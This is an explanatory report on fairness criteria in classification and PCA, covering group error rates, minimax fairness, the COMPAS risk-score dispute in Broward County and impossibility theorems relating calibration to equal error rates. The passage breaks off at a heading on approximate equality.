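# Equal error rates and lowest worst-group error as fairness criteria in classification and dimensionality reduction

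## What do group error rates and reconstruction errors measure?

Group fairness is a field of machine learning that studies how a predictive model's errors differ between groups of people, such as women and men or Black and white defendants. A model can be accurate on average and much less accurate for one group. For example, *Fairness Without Demographics in Repeated Loss Minimization* (Hashimoto, Srivastava and colleagues, 2018) points out that speech recognisers with high overall accuracy still make systematically more errors on minority accents. These gaps matter more when a model helps decide whether a court releases a defendant or whether a child-protection office investigates a family.

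One family of fairness criteria requires error rates to be equal across groups. Another requires the highest group error to be as low as possible, whatever gap between groups remains. Equal error rates are the older criterion in classification, and *Fair Decisions from Calibrated Scores* (2026) still lists them among three prominent criteria, alongside calibration and equal rates of positive decisions. *Minimax Group Fairness* (Diana, Gill and colleagues, 2021) credits *Minimax Pareto Fairness* (Martinez, Bertran and Sapiro, 2020) with introducing the worst-group criterion in classification. Both criteria also apply to methods that compress data before it is used for prediction, where the error is what the compression loses.

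### The classification table

A classifier sorts cases into classes, in this report two. For example, a tool might predict whether a person on parole will have a new arrest within two years, and flag some people as high risk. By convention, the outcome that prompts the assessment is called "positive", so a new arrest is a positive even though it is unwelcome. Each person falls into one of four cells, depending on the prediction and what later happened. The figures below are invented, for two groups of 1,000 people each.

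| | Group A, flagged | Group A, not flagged | Group B, flagged | Group B, not flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New arrest | 400 true positives | 100 false negatives | 100 true positives | 100 false negatives |
| No new arrest | 100 false positives | 400 true negatives | 100 false positives | 700 true negatives |

The base rate, the share of people for whom the outcome occurs, is 500 of 1,000 in group A and 200 of 1,000 in group B. Every other rate is a ratio of cells.

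| Rate | Calculation | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base rate | new arrests ÷ everyone | 50% | 20% |
| Overall error | both kinds of mistake ÷ everyone | 20% | 20% |
| False positive rate | false positives ÷ people with no new arrest | 20% | 12.5% |
| False negative rate | false negatives ÷ people with a new arrest | 20% | 50% |
| Positive predictive value | true positives ÷ people flagged | 80% | 50% |

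The tool makes the same number of false positives and the same number of false negatives in both groups, and the overall errors match. Yet it misses half of the new arrests in group B and only a fifth of those in group A. A flag is correct four times in five for group A and one time in two for group B. People with no new arrest fare worse in group A, where the tool flags one in five of them, compared with one in eight in group B. These rates differ between the groups because their denominators do. The false positive rate divides by the number of people with no new arrest, the false negative rate by the number with a new arrest, and the positive predictive value by the number the tool flagged.

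Berk, Heidari and colleagues (2017), in *Fairness in Criminal Justice Risk Assessments*, isolate the effect of the base rate with two invented parole tables, one for women and one for men. The tool's false positive and false negative rates are both 40% in each table, and the tables differ only in that the men's has twice as many parole failures. This difference alone changes how often the tool's predictions are wrong. Among people predicted to fail, the prediction is wrong for 40% of the women and 25% of the men. Among those predicted to succeed, it is wrong for 40% of the women and 57% of the men.

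A definition of "equal error" has to specify which error rate is equal. Berk and colleagues remark that equal overall accuracy is little used because it does not distinguish false positives from false negatives. Which kind of error matters more depends on the decision. Zafar, Valera and colleagues (2016), in *Fairness Beyond Disparate Treatment & Disparate Impact*, suggest equal false positive rates for pretrial risk assessment, where a false positive can put an innocent person in jail, and equal false negative rates for loans, where a false negative denies credit to someone who deserved it. The loan example reverses the convention by treating the good outcome as positive, so readers of this literature have to check each time which outcome counts as positive.

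### Scores, thresholds and calibration

Most risk tools give each person a risk score, and somebody chooses a threshold above which a score counts as high risk. For example, COMPAS, a commercial tool for criminal justice, scores defendants from 1 to 10.

The best threshold depends on how bad each kind of error is. Suppose the score is the probability p that a person has the predicted outcome, and that a false positive has a loss of 1 and a false negative a loss of c. Flagging the person then has an expected loss of 1 − p, and not flagging has an expected loss of c × p, so flagging is better whenever p exceeds 1/(1 + c). If the two errors are equally bad, the threshold is one half. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, cites estimates of c for recidivism prediction that range from 2.6 to more than 15. Those values put the threshold at about 0.28 and 0.06, which is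 a very wide range given that the threshold determines how many people a tool flags.

Treating a score as a probability makes sense only if the score is calibrated in every group, meaning that, for example, the outcome occurs for 80% of the people in each group who have a score of 0.8. Chouldechova uses a slightly weaker definition, under which people with the same score must have the same outcome rate in every group, but that rate need not equal the score. The textbook chapter *Classification* shows that relabelling the scores turns the weaker property into the stronger one.

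The table above could come from a perfectly calibrated score. Suppose 500 people in group A have a score of 0.8 and the other 500 have 0.2, while in group B 200 people have 0.5 and 800 have 0.125. Each score equals the arrest rate among the people who have it, and a threshold of 0.4 for both groups reproduces the table, including its unequal error rates.

Calibration is also a weaker guarantee than it sounds. If half of group A and a fifth of group B had the outcome, a score that assigned 0.5 to everyone in A and 0.2 to everyone in B would be calibrated, though it would not separate any two members of the same group. Calibration doesn't establish any one person's prospects. Models are also often calibrated without any step to make them fair. *Classification* reports an example in which a random forest, a standard model that combines many decision trees, predicted income from census data for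 California, Texas and Florida. Without a fairness step, its scores were close to calibrated for the three largest racial groups and for both sexes.

Moving the threshold trades one kind of mistake for the other. The receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve shows this trade-off by plotting, for each threshold, the false positive rate on the horizontal axis and the true positive rate (one minus the false negative rate) on the vertical axis. At a threshold of 0.4, group A is at (20%, 80%) and group B is at (12.5%, 50%). Raising the threshold to 0.6 changes nothing for group A, but the tool no longer flags anyone in group B, so that group's point moves to (0%, 0%). Lowering the threshold to 0.15 flags everyone in group A, which moves its point to (100%, 100%), and leaves group B where it was at 0.4. A score with many levels gives many such points, which together form the curve.

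The area under the curve is a common summary of how well a score ranks people. It equals the chance that a random person with the outcome has a higher score than a random person without it, counting ties as half. Here it is 0.80 for group A and 0.69 for group B. Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016), in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, draw a separate curve for each group, because their criterion of equalised odds requires every group to have the same true positive and false positive rates.

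False positive rates can differ greatly between groups in practice. According to a December 2025 news report in the AI Incident Database, analysts examined the face-search tool of the United Kingdom's police national database at a lower setting and found false positive rates of 0.04% for white subjects, 4% for Asian subjects and 5.5% for Black subjects. The Home Office said it had since tested and bought a new algorithm with no statistically significant bias.

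### Group error and the two objectives

A more general notion covers all these rates. A loss function assigns a number to each prediction according to how wrong it is. In classification the usual choice is 1 for a mistake and 0 for a correct answer, but a squared distance works too. The group error of a model h on group k is the average loss over the members of that group. In the notation of Diana and colleagues, where Gₖ is the group and |Gₖ| its size:

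εₖ(h) = (1/|Gₖ|) × the sum of L(h(x), y) over all (x, y) in Gₖ

Here x is a person's recorded features, y is the true outcome and L is the loss. With the 0-or-1 loss, εₖ(h) is the share of the group that the model misclassifies. Averaging the loss only over members with no new arrest gives the false positive rate.

The error over the whole population is the average of the group errors, weighted by group size, and this is how a bad result for a small group disappears from view. If 95% of people belong to a group with an error of 4%, and 5% belong to a group with an error of 40%, the overall error is

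0.95 × 4% + 0.05 × 40% = 5.8%.

Ordinary training, or empirical risk minimisation, searches for the model with the lowest average error over all the data. Cutting the small group's error from 40% to 20% would lower that average by one percentage point, and so would cutting the large group's from 4% to just under 3%. The training objective therefore favours neither improvement.

Both families of fairness criteria replace or restrict this average. The first requires, for every pair of groups j and k,

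εⱼ(h) = εₖ(h).

In practice designers usually allow a small tolerance, as *Toward a Fairness-Aware Scoring System for Algorithmic Decision-Making* (2021) does by letting the errors of any two groups differ by at most a chosen amount δ. The equation is a constraint, and very bad models can satisfy it, so designers combine it with a search for the lowest average error among the models that comply. The second family, minimax fairness, has an objective of its own:

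minₕ maxₖ εₖ(h)

A model h has the lowest worst-group error if its highest group error is no larger than any other model's. Several models can tie, and Diana and colleagues break the tie by picking the one with the lowest overall error.

Suppose only three models are available, and the two groups are the same size.

| Model | Error, group A | Error, group B | Average error |
|---|---|---|---|
| North | 8% | 30% | 19% |
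| South | 16% | 25% | 20.5% |
| West | 30% | 30% | 30% |

Ordinary training selects North. The minimax objective selects South, whose highest group error is 25%. Exact equality selects West.

A model Pareto-dominates another if its error is no higher for any group and lower for at least one. North dominates West, since group A does far better and group B does no worse. South also dominates West. Neither North nor South dominates the other, because switching between them helps one group and hurts the other. Models that no available model dominates make up the Pareto front, and Martinez and colleagues describe them as doing "no unnecessary harm". The numbers in the table were chosen to make equality look wasteful. Martinez and colleagues prove that if the front contains a model with equal group errors, that model also satisfies the minimax criterion, so the two families agree.

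### Principal component analysis and reconstruction error

Some models summarise data instead of predicting an outcome. Principal component analysis (PCA) does this for data with too many measurements to handle comfortably. With n measurements per person, each person is a point in n-dimensional space, and a data set is a cloud of points. PCA replaces each person's n numbers with d numbers, where d is smaller than n.

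It starts by subtracting the mean of each measurement, so that the cloud is centred on zero. It then finds the direction along which the points vary most, next the direction of greatest remaining variation at right angles to the first, and so on until it has d directions. Together these span a flat subspace: a line if d is 1, a plane if d is 2. Each point x moves to the nearest point of that subspace, its projection x̂. Pythagoras's theorem links what survives to what does not:

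‖x‖² = ‖x̂‖² + ‖x − x̂‖²

Summed over all points, the first term on the right measures the variance that the projection keeps, and the second is the reconstruction error, the squared distance between the original data and their projection. Because the left-hand side depends only on the data, the directions that keep the most variance also give the smallest reconstruction error.

Jolliffe and Cadima (2016), in *Principal component analysis*, illustrate the method with 88 fossil teeth of an early mammal, each with nine measurements. The first direction accounts for 78.8% of the variance and represents overall size. The second accounts for 16.7% and represents shape, contrasting length with height and width. A two-dimensional plot of the teeth along these two directions therefore keeps 95.5% of the variance.

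The remaining few per cent of the variance may be split unevenly between groups. Suppose two groups of equal size have the same means on two uncorrelated measurements. The variances of the first and second measurements are 9 and 1 in group A, and 1 and 4 in group B. The pooled variances are 5 and 2.5, so a one-dimensional PCA keeps the first measurement and drops the second. Group A loses 1 of its total variance of 10, while group B loses 4 of its 5, which is most of the variation among its members.

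Group size is only part of the reason. In this example, PCA would switch to the direction that suits group B only if B made up more than about 73% of the data, because group A's wider spread adds more to the pooled variance. Samadi, Tantipongpipat and colleagues (2018), in *The Price of Fair PCA*, found a similar effect in a standard collection of face photographs, where PCA reconstructed women's faces less accurately than men's even when the researchers sampled both sexes with equal probability.

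Both objectives also apply to PCA if εₖ(h) is replaced with each group's average reconstruction error. But some groups have high reconstruction error under any d-dimensional projection, so Samadi and colleagues compare marginal loss, which is a group's average error minus the average error under its own best d-dimensional projection.

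## What did the dispute over the COMPAS risk scores show?

Much of the research on equal error rates grew out of a dispute over a risk tool in one Florida county. COMPAS (Correctional Offender Management Profiling for Alternative Sanctions) is a product of Northpointe, which now trades as equivant. According to *Understanding risk with FOTRES?*, it dates from the 1990s and is one of the most used risk assessment tools in the United States. After an arrest, a defendant answers 137 questions, such as how many of their friends take illegal drugs, and the software returns scores from 1 to 10. Northpointe labels 1 to 4 as low risk, 5 to 7 as medium and 8 to 10 as high.

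The COMPAS formula is a trade secret, so outsiders cannot check which answers affect the score. The company equivant stated in its *Official Response to Science Advances* that most of the 137 items record a person's needs and are not used in the risk score.

The sheriff's office in Broward County, Florida, held the scores, and the county used them mainly to decide whether to release or detain defendants before trial. Each pretrial defendant had at least three scores, for the risk of any new offence, of a violent offence and of missing a court date. The dispute was mostly about the score for any new offence.

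### ProPublica's analysis

In 2016 the investigative news organisation ProPublica published a story that called the tool biased against Black people. Its *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* describes the method. The reporters used a public records request to get the scores of all 18,610 people whom the county had assessed in 2013 and 2014, and kept the 11,757 who were assessed before trial. They then searched public criminal records up to 1 April 2016, matching people by name and date of birth. In a random sample of 400 cases, 3.75% of the matches were wrong.

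ProPublica counted a person as a recidivist if they were arrested again within two years, excluding traffic tickets and arrests for missing a court hearing. It took the two-year period from Northpointe's guide for practitioners. It treated everyone with a score of 5 or more as flagged because, according to the guide, medium and high scores draw more interest from supervision agencies than low ones. After dropping people with too short a record, it had 7,214 defendants, including 3,696 who were Black and 2,454 who were white.

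| | Black, flagged | Black, not flagged | White, flagged | White, not flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New arrest | 1,369 | 532 | 505 | 461 |
| No new arrest | 805 | 990 | 349 | 1,139 |

Among people with no new arrest, COMPAS flagged 45% of the Black defendants and 23% of the white defendants. Among people with a new arrest, it failed to flag 28% of the Black defendants and 48% of the white defendants. Both kinds of error therefore disadvantaged Black defendants, who were more often flagged by mistake and less often benefited from a mistakenly low score.

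ProPublica also ran a regression that adjusted for age, sex, earlier crimes and whether the person was later arrested again. Black defendants were still 45% more likely than white defendants to have a medium or high score.

### The replies from Northpointe and from Flores and colleagues

Three Northpointe researchers, William Dieterich, Christina Mendoza and Tim Brennan, replied the same year. They looked at what share of the people flagged by COMPAS had a new arrest. In ProPublica's data, that share is 63% for Black defendants and 59% for white defendants, which is close to predictive parity. Barenstein (2019), in *ProPublica’s COMPAS Data Revisited*, notes that another of their main complaints was that ProPublica had not reported overall accuracy, which was similar for the two races. In the table above, it is 64% for Black defendants and 67% for white defendants.

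A second reply, *False Positives, False Negatives, and False Analyses*, came from Flores, Bechtel and Lowenkamp, three criminal justice researchers with no stake in the product. They used ProPublica's data on 5,278 Black and white defendants to check whether a given score corresponded to the same rate of new arrests in both groups.

| COMPAS label | New arrest, Black defendants | New arrest, white defendants |
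|---|---|---|
| Low | 35% | 29% |
| Medium | 56% | 53% |
| High | 75% | 73% |

The rates are similar, and where they differ the Black rate is higher, so by this test the score was slightly lenient towards Black defendants. The area under the ROC curve was 0.70 for Black defendants and 0.69 for white defendants, so the score ranked people about equally well within each group. In a regression that included the COMPAS score, race did not improve the prediction of a new arrest by a statistically significant amount. The rates differed more for violent crime. Among people with a high violence score, 47% of the Black defendants and 38% of the white defendants were arrested for a violent offence.

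Flores and colleagues also made several more specific objections of varying strength. One was that ProPublica had merged medium scores with high ones, and they recommended also trying a cut that flagged only high scores. But in their own table, that cut gives false positive rates of 14% for Black defendants and 5% for white defendants. Both rates are lower than with the merged scores, but the ratio between them is larger. ProPublica had tried the same cut and got 16% and 5%.

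They also objected that Northpointe designed the recidivism scale for people on probation, so it should not have been tested on a pretrial sample. This objection is a reasonable defence of the product but a weaker defence of Broward County, which was using the scores on pretrial defendants.

The objection to one of ProPublica's significance tests is stronger. ProPublica estimated that high-risk white defendants were 3.61 times as likely to reoffend as low-risk white defendants, compared with 2.99 times for Black defendants, and concluded that the score worked differently for the two groups. The p-value was 0.0574, above even the usual threshold of 0.05, despite a sample of more than 10,000 people.

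Flores and colleagues also found it odd that the other regression used a later arrest to predict an earlier score. A false positive rate does something very similar, since it compares the earlier scores of people with the same outcome, so the objection is really to the question ProPublica asked.

### One table, two denominators

Both sides computed their main figures correctly. The scores flagged 805 Black defendants and 349 white defendants who had no new arrest. ProPublica divided each number by all defendants in that group with no new arrest, which gives 45% and 23%. Northpointe divided each number by all flagged defendants in that group, which gives 37% and 41%. The same mistakes therefore produce a much higher error rate for Black defendants in ProPublica's calculation and a slightly higher one for white defendants in Northpointe's.

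Which group has the higher rate of missed arrests also depends on the denominator. Among defendants who were arrested again, 28% of Black defendants and 48% of white defendants had not been flagged. Among defendants who were not flagged, 35% of Black defendants and 29% of white defendants were arrested again.

The two sides disagreed about which rate must be equal for a tool to be fair, and neither had hidden the figures that supported the other. ProPublica reported that flagged Black defendants had new arrests slightly more often than flagged white defendants. Flores and colleagues, using ProPublica's cutoff, published false positive rates of 42% for Black defendants and 22% for white defendants. In this sample, 51% of Black defendants and 39% of white defendants had a new arrest. Researchers soon proved that an imperfect tool cannot equalise both sets of rates when base rates differ like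 this.

Minimax fairness uses each group's overall error rate. COMPAS was wrong about 36% of Black defendants and 33% of white defendants, so Black defendants were the worse-off group by this measure. The difference is only three percentage points because the large gaps in false positives and false negatives mostly cancel out.

The argument was almost entirely about race, but ProPublica's data also show that the scores clearly failed Northpointe's own standard when men and women are compared. Over two years, about 61% of men with a high score reoffended, compared with 48% of women, so a high score overstated the risk for women relative to men. Northpointe sold a separate version for women, which Broward County did not use.

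A false positive in all these tables is a flag, which doesn't always lead to detention. Barenstein cautions that it is unclear how much judges rely on the score when they set bail, but he cites a 2018 study by Bo Cowgill that found a non-trivial effect at the boundaries between score labels.

### An error in the two-year sample

For three years researchers used ProPublica's files unchanged. Barenstein, an economist at the US Federal Trade Commission working in a personal capacity, then plotted the defendants by the date of their COMPAS assessment and found an error in the two-year file. ProPublica's records ended on 1 April 2016, so nobody assessed after 1 April 2014 could have a full two years of follow-up. ProPublica had correctly removed these people if they had no new arrest, but had kept them if they had one. As a result, the file contained 998 extra recidivists, 44% more than it should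 have.

Removing them lowers the overall rate of new arrests from 45.1% to 36.2%. The table shows the effect on each group. The overall errors in the last row follow from the accuracy figures Barenstein reports.

| Rate | Black, original | Black, corrected | White, original | White, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base rate | 51% | 43% | 39% | 30% |
| False positive rate | 45% | 45% | 23% | 23% |
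| False negative rate | 28% | 28% | 48% | 49% |
| Positive predictive value | 63% | 55% | 59% | 49% |
| Overall error | 36% | 38% | 33% | 31% |

ProPublica's central finding still holds. The false positive rate cannot change, because it is calculated only from people with no new arrest, and the file already included them correctly. The false negative rate could have changed, but 62% of the 998 extra people had a medium or high score, almost the same share as among the other recidivists (63%).

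Correcting the data lowers the predictive value of the COMPAS scores. Only about half of the people whom COMPAS flagged had a new arrest within two years, rather than the roughly 60% that both sides had used. The gap in predictive value between the races also grows from about four percentage points to six. Northpointe had used the same faulty data without noticing the problem, as had Flores and colleagues.

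The gap in overall error doubles, from about three percentage points to more than six, a change Barenstein does not discuss. With fewer recidivists in the sample, false positives count for more of the total error. False positives are the more common mistake for Black defendants and the less common one for white defendants, so overall error rises for Black defendants and falls for white defendants. Comparisons of worst-group error therefore depend on which version of the data set is used.

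ProPublica's original two-year file is still in use. *Empirical Likelihood-Based Fairness Auditing* (2026) tests a new auditing method on it, flags defendants who score 5 or more, and reports a lower predictive value for white defendants than for all defendants together. The corrected figures show a difference in the same direction, but the predictive values calculated from the original file are too high.

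### Lay people and a two-feature model

COMPAS gets about a third of its predictions wrong. In 2018, Julia Dressel, then an undergraduate at Dartmouth College, and Hany Farid used the Broward data to test whether it is any better than much simpler methods. Dartmouth's *Court Software May Be No More Accurate than Web Survey Takers* (2018) presented their result as evidence against claims that such tools are more accurate and fairer than people.

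*The limits of human predictions of recidivism* (Lin, Jung and colleagues, 2020) describes a study in which Dressel and Farid recruited 400 people online and showed each of them 50 short descriptions of real defendants. Each description gave the defendant's sex, age, current charge and numbers of adult and juvenile offences. Participants predicted whether the defendant would commit another crime within two years. They were right 62% of the time on average, compared with 65% for COMPAS.

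Holsinger, Lowenkamp and colleagues, in *A Rejoinder to Dressel and Farid*, replied that the experiment had made the task unusually easy. The descriptions contained almost nothing except strong predictors of crime, whereas a judge has to pick these out of a thick file. Participants learned after every answer whether they had been right, which judges rarely do. They were paid one dollar, plus a five-dollar bonus if they were right more than 65% of the time. COMPAS had also done better than the participants, by a small but statistically significant margin.

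Lin and colleagues tested these objections with 645 new participants. Under conditions close to the original, they got nearly the same result, with 64% accuracy for people and 65% for COMPAS. But the algorithms did better than people in three other data sets. One covered arrests for violent crime in Broward County, and only 11% of defendants had such an arrest. COMPAS was right 89% of the time, people who received feedback 83%, and people without feedback 60%, because they kept overestimating the risk. However, a rule that predicts no violence for anybody would also be right 89% of the time. Ranking gives better evidence for the algorithms. In a data set from a southwestern state, participants received fuller descriptions and no feedback. The half of defendants they rated riskiest included 58% of the recidivists, compared with 74% for an established risk tool and 80% for the researchers'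 own model.

The comparison with lay people holds only under favourable conditions. Dressel and Farid's other experiment, which matters more for fairness, trained a standard statistical model on two features, age and total number of previous convictions. Chicago Policy Review's *Can an Algorithm Identify Repeat Offenders?* reports that the model performed almost identically to COMPAS in accuracy and bias. The gap in error rates therefore doesn't depend on a secret formula or on questions about a defendant's friends. Publishing the COMPAS formula would make it easier to examine, but a transparent tool built on age and criminal record would have much the same gap.

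A better score than COMPAS could reduce both false positives and false negatives, which changing the threshold cannot do. On the original Broward task, Lin and colleagues built a model from the same few facts their participants saw, and it was right 68% of the time, three percentage points more than COMPAS. *The Overstated Cost of AI Fairness in Criminal Justice* (2026), a law paper, makes the general point that cutting false positives need not increase false negatives, and reports that its own results support this.

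### Arrest as a stand-in for crime

Every figure so far counts a new arrest as a new crime. But police never solve some crimes, and they sometimes arrest innocent people. In a preprint of their reply, Flores and colleagues list this reliance on new arrests as one limitation of their analysis. Dressel and Farid raised the same problem, noting that Black people are almost four times as likely as white people to be arrested for drug offences.

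If police catch reoffenders in one group more often than in another, the recorded outcomes are biased, and so are the error rates. Suppose a flagged white defendant commits a burglary but is never caught. He counts as a false positive in the data, though the flag was correct. This makes the white false positive rate too high and the white predictive value too low. An unflagged burglar who escapes arrest counts as a correct prediction and also adds to the number of people recorded as not reoffending.

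The corrected Broward figures can show how much this might matter. The second and third rows below assume that police arrest every reoffender in one group and 80% (an invented figure) in the other, that within each group a reoffender's chance of arrest does not depend on the COMPAS score, and that nobody is arrested without cause.

| Assumption | False positive rate, Black / white | False negative rate, Black / white | Predictive value, Black / white |
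|---|---|---|---|
| Arrests match crimes | 45% / 23% | 28% / 49% | 55% / 49% |
| Police miss a fifth of white reoffenders | 45% / 20% | 28% / 49% | 55% / 61% |
| Police miss a fifth of Black reoffenders | 39% / 23% | 28% / 49% | 68% / 49% |

In the second row, the predictive values change order, so a flag would be a less reliable sign of reoffending for Black defendants than for white defendants. Northpointe's defence would then fail by its own criterion. The order changes once white reoffenders are about 11% less likely than Black reoffenders to be arrested. In the third row, the false positive gap shrinks, but much of it remains.

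The false negative rates stay the same only under the assumption that arrest does not depend on the score. But police may watch people with long criminal records more closely, and these people tend to have high scores. In that case, reoffenders whom COMPAS did not flag are more likely to escape arrest, so the actual false negative rate is higher than the recorded one.

*Fairness Evaluation in Presence of Biased Noisy Labels* (2020) develops a formal version of this exercise, called a sensitivity analysis, and applies it to COMPAS and to a tool built on Pennsylvania sentencing data. It shows that a model can look fair at predicting new arrests but be unfair at predicting new crimes. More data of the same kind would not reveal the problem, because developers train and evaluate these tools on the same kind of record, either arrests or convictions.

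One common response to bias in arrest data is to look only at violent crime, on the theory that police pursue it more evenly. *On the Validity of Arrest as a Proxy for Offense* (2021) tested that theory with national data on reported incidents and found that the likelihood of arrest for a violent crime varied with features of the offence, including the offender's race. Using only arrests for violent crime therefore doesn't guarantee an unbiased label.

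Researchers still use the Broward records despite these problems. *Fairness Is More Than Algorithms* (2025) uses them to study how long defendants go before a new arrest, and whether anything besides the risk score contributes to racial differences in that time. The weaknesses it lists in the data include differences in policing and a lack of information about income and community support. The court and jail records that ProPublica collected omit crimes that never led to an arrest, so they cannot show which row of the table above is closest to the truth.

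## Why can error rates and predictive values not all be equal?

Each side in the COMPAS dispute asked for an equality that seems reasonable. Arithmetic on the classification table shows that a tool can almost never satisfy both when base rates differ.

### Chouldechova's identity

Chouldechova showed this with an equation that links the base rate (p), the false positive rate (FPR), the false negative rate (FNR) and the positive predictive value (PPV). Deriving it for a group of N people takes three steps.

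1. In the group, pN people have a new arrest. The tool flags a share 1 − FNR of them, which gives (1 − FNR) × pN true positives.
2. A share PPV of all flags is correct, so there are (1 − PPV)/PPV false positives for every true positive.
3. The false positive rate is the number of false positives divided by the (1 − p)N people with no new arrest, and N cancels out:

FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR)

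Suppose a tool has a predictive value of 70% and a false negative rate of 30% in each of two groups of 1,000 people. In the first group, the base rate is 50%, so the tool correctly flags 350 of the 500 people with a new arrest. For a predictive value of 70%, it must flag 500 people, so 150 flags are mistakes and the false positive rate is 150/500, or 30%. In the second group, the base rate is 30%, so the tool correctly flags 210 of the 300 people with a new arrest and wrongly flags 90 others. The false positive rate is then 90/700, or 12.9%.

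A designer can choose which of the three rates differs between the groups, but one of them has to.

| Rate that differs | Base rate 50% | Base rate 30% |
|---|---|---|
| False positive rate | FPR 30%, FNR 30%, PPV 70% | FPR 12.9%, FNR 30%, PPV 70% |
| False negative rate | FPR 12.9%, FNR 70%, PPV 70% | FPR 12.9%, FNR 30%, PPV 70% |
| Predictive value | FPR 30%, FNR 30%, PPV 70% | FPR 30%, FNR 30%, PPV 50% |

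*Fairness Metrics* (2020) notes that equal opportunity and predictive parity are compatible if false positive rates may differ, and the first row is an example. In the second row, the tool lowers the first group's false positive rate to match the second group's by missing 70% of the new arrests in the first group. It could not raise the second group's rate to match the first's instead, because with a predictive value of 70%, the second group's rate could not exceed 18.4% even if the tool caught every new arrest.

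The predictive value, false positive rate and false negative rate can all be equal across groups if the base rates are equal or the tool is always right. They can also be equal if the tool never flags anyone by mistake. Its predictive value is then 100% and its false positive rate is zero in both groups, and it can miss the same share of new arrests in each, whatever the base rates. No risk tool discussed here comes close to avoiding all mistaken flags.

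Chouldechova concluded that COMPAS must have unequal error rates at any threshold where it has predictive parity, because the base rates in the data differ. This is correct, but the identity does not determine which error rate must differ or by how much, so it does not show that the particular gaps COMPAS had were unavoidable.

### The theorem for scores

The identity applies to a tool that either flags a person or does not. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a similar theorem for the scores themselves. It has three conditions:

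- The score is calibrated within each group.
- People without the outcome have the same average score in both groups.
- People with the outcome have the same average score in both groups.

The last two conditions correspond to equal false positive and false negative rates. Under the theorem, a score can meet all three conditions only if the groups have equal base rates or the available data allow perfect prediction.

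The proof is short. If a score is calibrated, the scores in a group add up to the number of people with the outcome, so the group's average score equals its base rate p. Let x be the average score of people without the outcome and y the average score of people with it. Then

(1 − p)x + py = p, which rearranges to (1 − p)x = p(1 − y).

The second and third conditions require x and y to be the same in both groups. With a base rate of 50%, the equation gives x = 1 − y. With a base rate of 30%, it gives x = 3/7 × (1 − y). Both can be true only if x = 0 and y = 1, so everyone with the outcome has a score of 1 and everyone else has a score of 0.

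When the base rates are equal, giving everybody the base rate as a score meets all the conditions, though more informative scores may also meet them. The theorem holds however the scores are assigned, even if a human assigns them or the method uses each person's group. It also rules out the loophole above, because calibration also applies to the people the tool does not flag.

### Calibration with one equal error

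*On Fairness and Calibration* (Pleiss, Raghavan and colleagues, 2017) examines how much of equalised odds can be kept if scores must be calibrated. It measures errors by average scores, so the false positive error is x in the notation above and the false negative error is 1 − y. When the false negative error is plotted against the false positive error, the calibrated scores for a group all lie on a straight line through the origin, with slope (1 − p)/p. Groups with different base rates have different lines, which meet only at the origin, where prediction is perfect. But a designer can choose a point on each line so that the groups have the same false positive error, the same false negative error, or the same weighted sum of the two.

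To reach such a pair of points, the designer has to make the score worse for the group with the lower error. The designer picks some members of that group at random and replaces their scores with the group's base rate, which keeps the score calibrated. Suppose the base rates are 50% and 40%, and the false negative errors are 0.32 and 0.40. Calibration then fixes the false positive errors at 0.32 and 0.27. To raise the first group's false negative error to 0.40, the designer has to replace the scores of 44% of its members. This also raises the group's false positive error to 0.40, so the gap in false positive errors grows from 0.05 to 0.13.

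Pleiss and colleagues proved that no other method achieves lower errors under these constraints, assuming nobody can improve the original scores. They called the result unsatisfactory because it helps nobody in the other group and bases consequential decisions on chance. Adding a second equal-error constraint makes it impossible again to satisfy all the constraints together.

Pleiss and colleagues tried the method on three data sets. For income prediction, they equalised false negative errors between men and women, but this widened the gap in false positive errors. For heart disease, they equalised a weighted sum of the errors between middle-aged and older adults with little added error, mainly because the sums were already nearly equal. For COMPAS, there was no solution, because matching the false positive error for Black defendants would have required scores for white defendants that were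 less informative than giving them all the same score. They concluded that it would be most useful to improve predictions for the group with the higher error, by using more data or more relevant features.

The conflict is less severe if the scores must be calibrated but only the flags must have equal error rates. *An Accounting Identity for Algorithmic Fairness* (Elzayn and Goldin, 2026) cites work by Reich and Vijaykumar showing that these two requirements can be compatible. Chouldechova's identity implies that the flags will still have unequal predictive values.

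### Equal selection rates

Some audits compare neither error rates nor predictive values, but the share of each group that a tool selects. Bargh, Choenni and ter Braak (2026), in *Unravelling the (In)compatibility of Statistical-Parity and Equalized-Odds*, examine when equal selection rates are compatible with equalised odds. The share of a group that a tool selects is p × TPR + (1 − p) × FPR, where TPR is the true positive rate. If two groups have the same TPR and FPR, their selection rates differ by

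(p₁ − p₂) × (TPR − FPR).

This is zero only if the base rates are equal or the TPR equals the FPR. In the second case, the tool selects people with and without the outcome at the same rate, so it does no better than chance.

In an invented example, a bank preselects mortgage applicants. The positive outcome is repaying on time, and its base rate is 33% for experienced workers and 10% for young workers.

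| Tool | Selected, experienced / young | TPR, experienced / young | FPR, experienced / young |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 30% / 30% | 30% / 30% | 30% / 30% |
| B | 43% / 34% | 70% / 70% | 30% / 30% |
| C | 30% / 30% | 70% / 70% | 10% / 26% |

Tool A satisfies both criteria, but it effectively selects people at random. A perfectly accurate tool would not satisfy both, because it would select 33% of one group and 10% of the other. The underlying result predates the work of Bargh and colleagues, who add a graphical proof and a warning to auditors. Selection rates are popular because auditors can measure them without knowing the true outcomes, but tool C would pass an audit of selection rates alone and tool B would fail it.

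The third pairing, equal selection and calibration, is also impossible when base rates differ. If a score is calibrated, its average in each group equals that group's base rate, so the scores cannot have the same distribution in both groups.

### Finite lists of criteria

In *The Pokémon Theorem*, Smola and Smola (2026) derive all three of these conflicts from one framework. Their main result is that if the two groups' data differ at all, satisfying any finite list of criteria does not rule out violating another, even when base rates are equal.

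In this framework, a criterion is a function of people's features whose average must be the same in both groups. The difference between the groups' data is a vector, δ, in a space that can have infinitely many dimensions. Each criterion has a direction in this space and holds if that direction is at right angles to δ. Even if every criterion on the list holds, the criterion that points along δ is violated, because the groups differ and so δ is not zero.

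The theorem is sound, but how much it matters in practice depends on what one means by fairness. It shows that a finite list of criteria cannot establish that two groups have identical data, and few people would demand that of a fair model. The violated criterion may compare something morally unimportant. Smola and Smola also note that a finite list is enough to check a narrower class of criteria, such as all linear combinations of a fixed number of features. Longer lists can leave less unchecked. In the COMPAS data, the difference remaining after the best two criteria was too small to measure, but those criteria were mathematical directions chosen to fit the data, not familiar ones such as equal error rates.

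### Approximate equality

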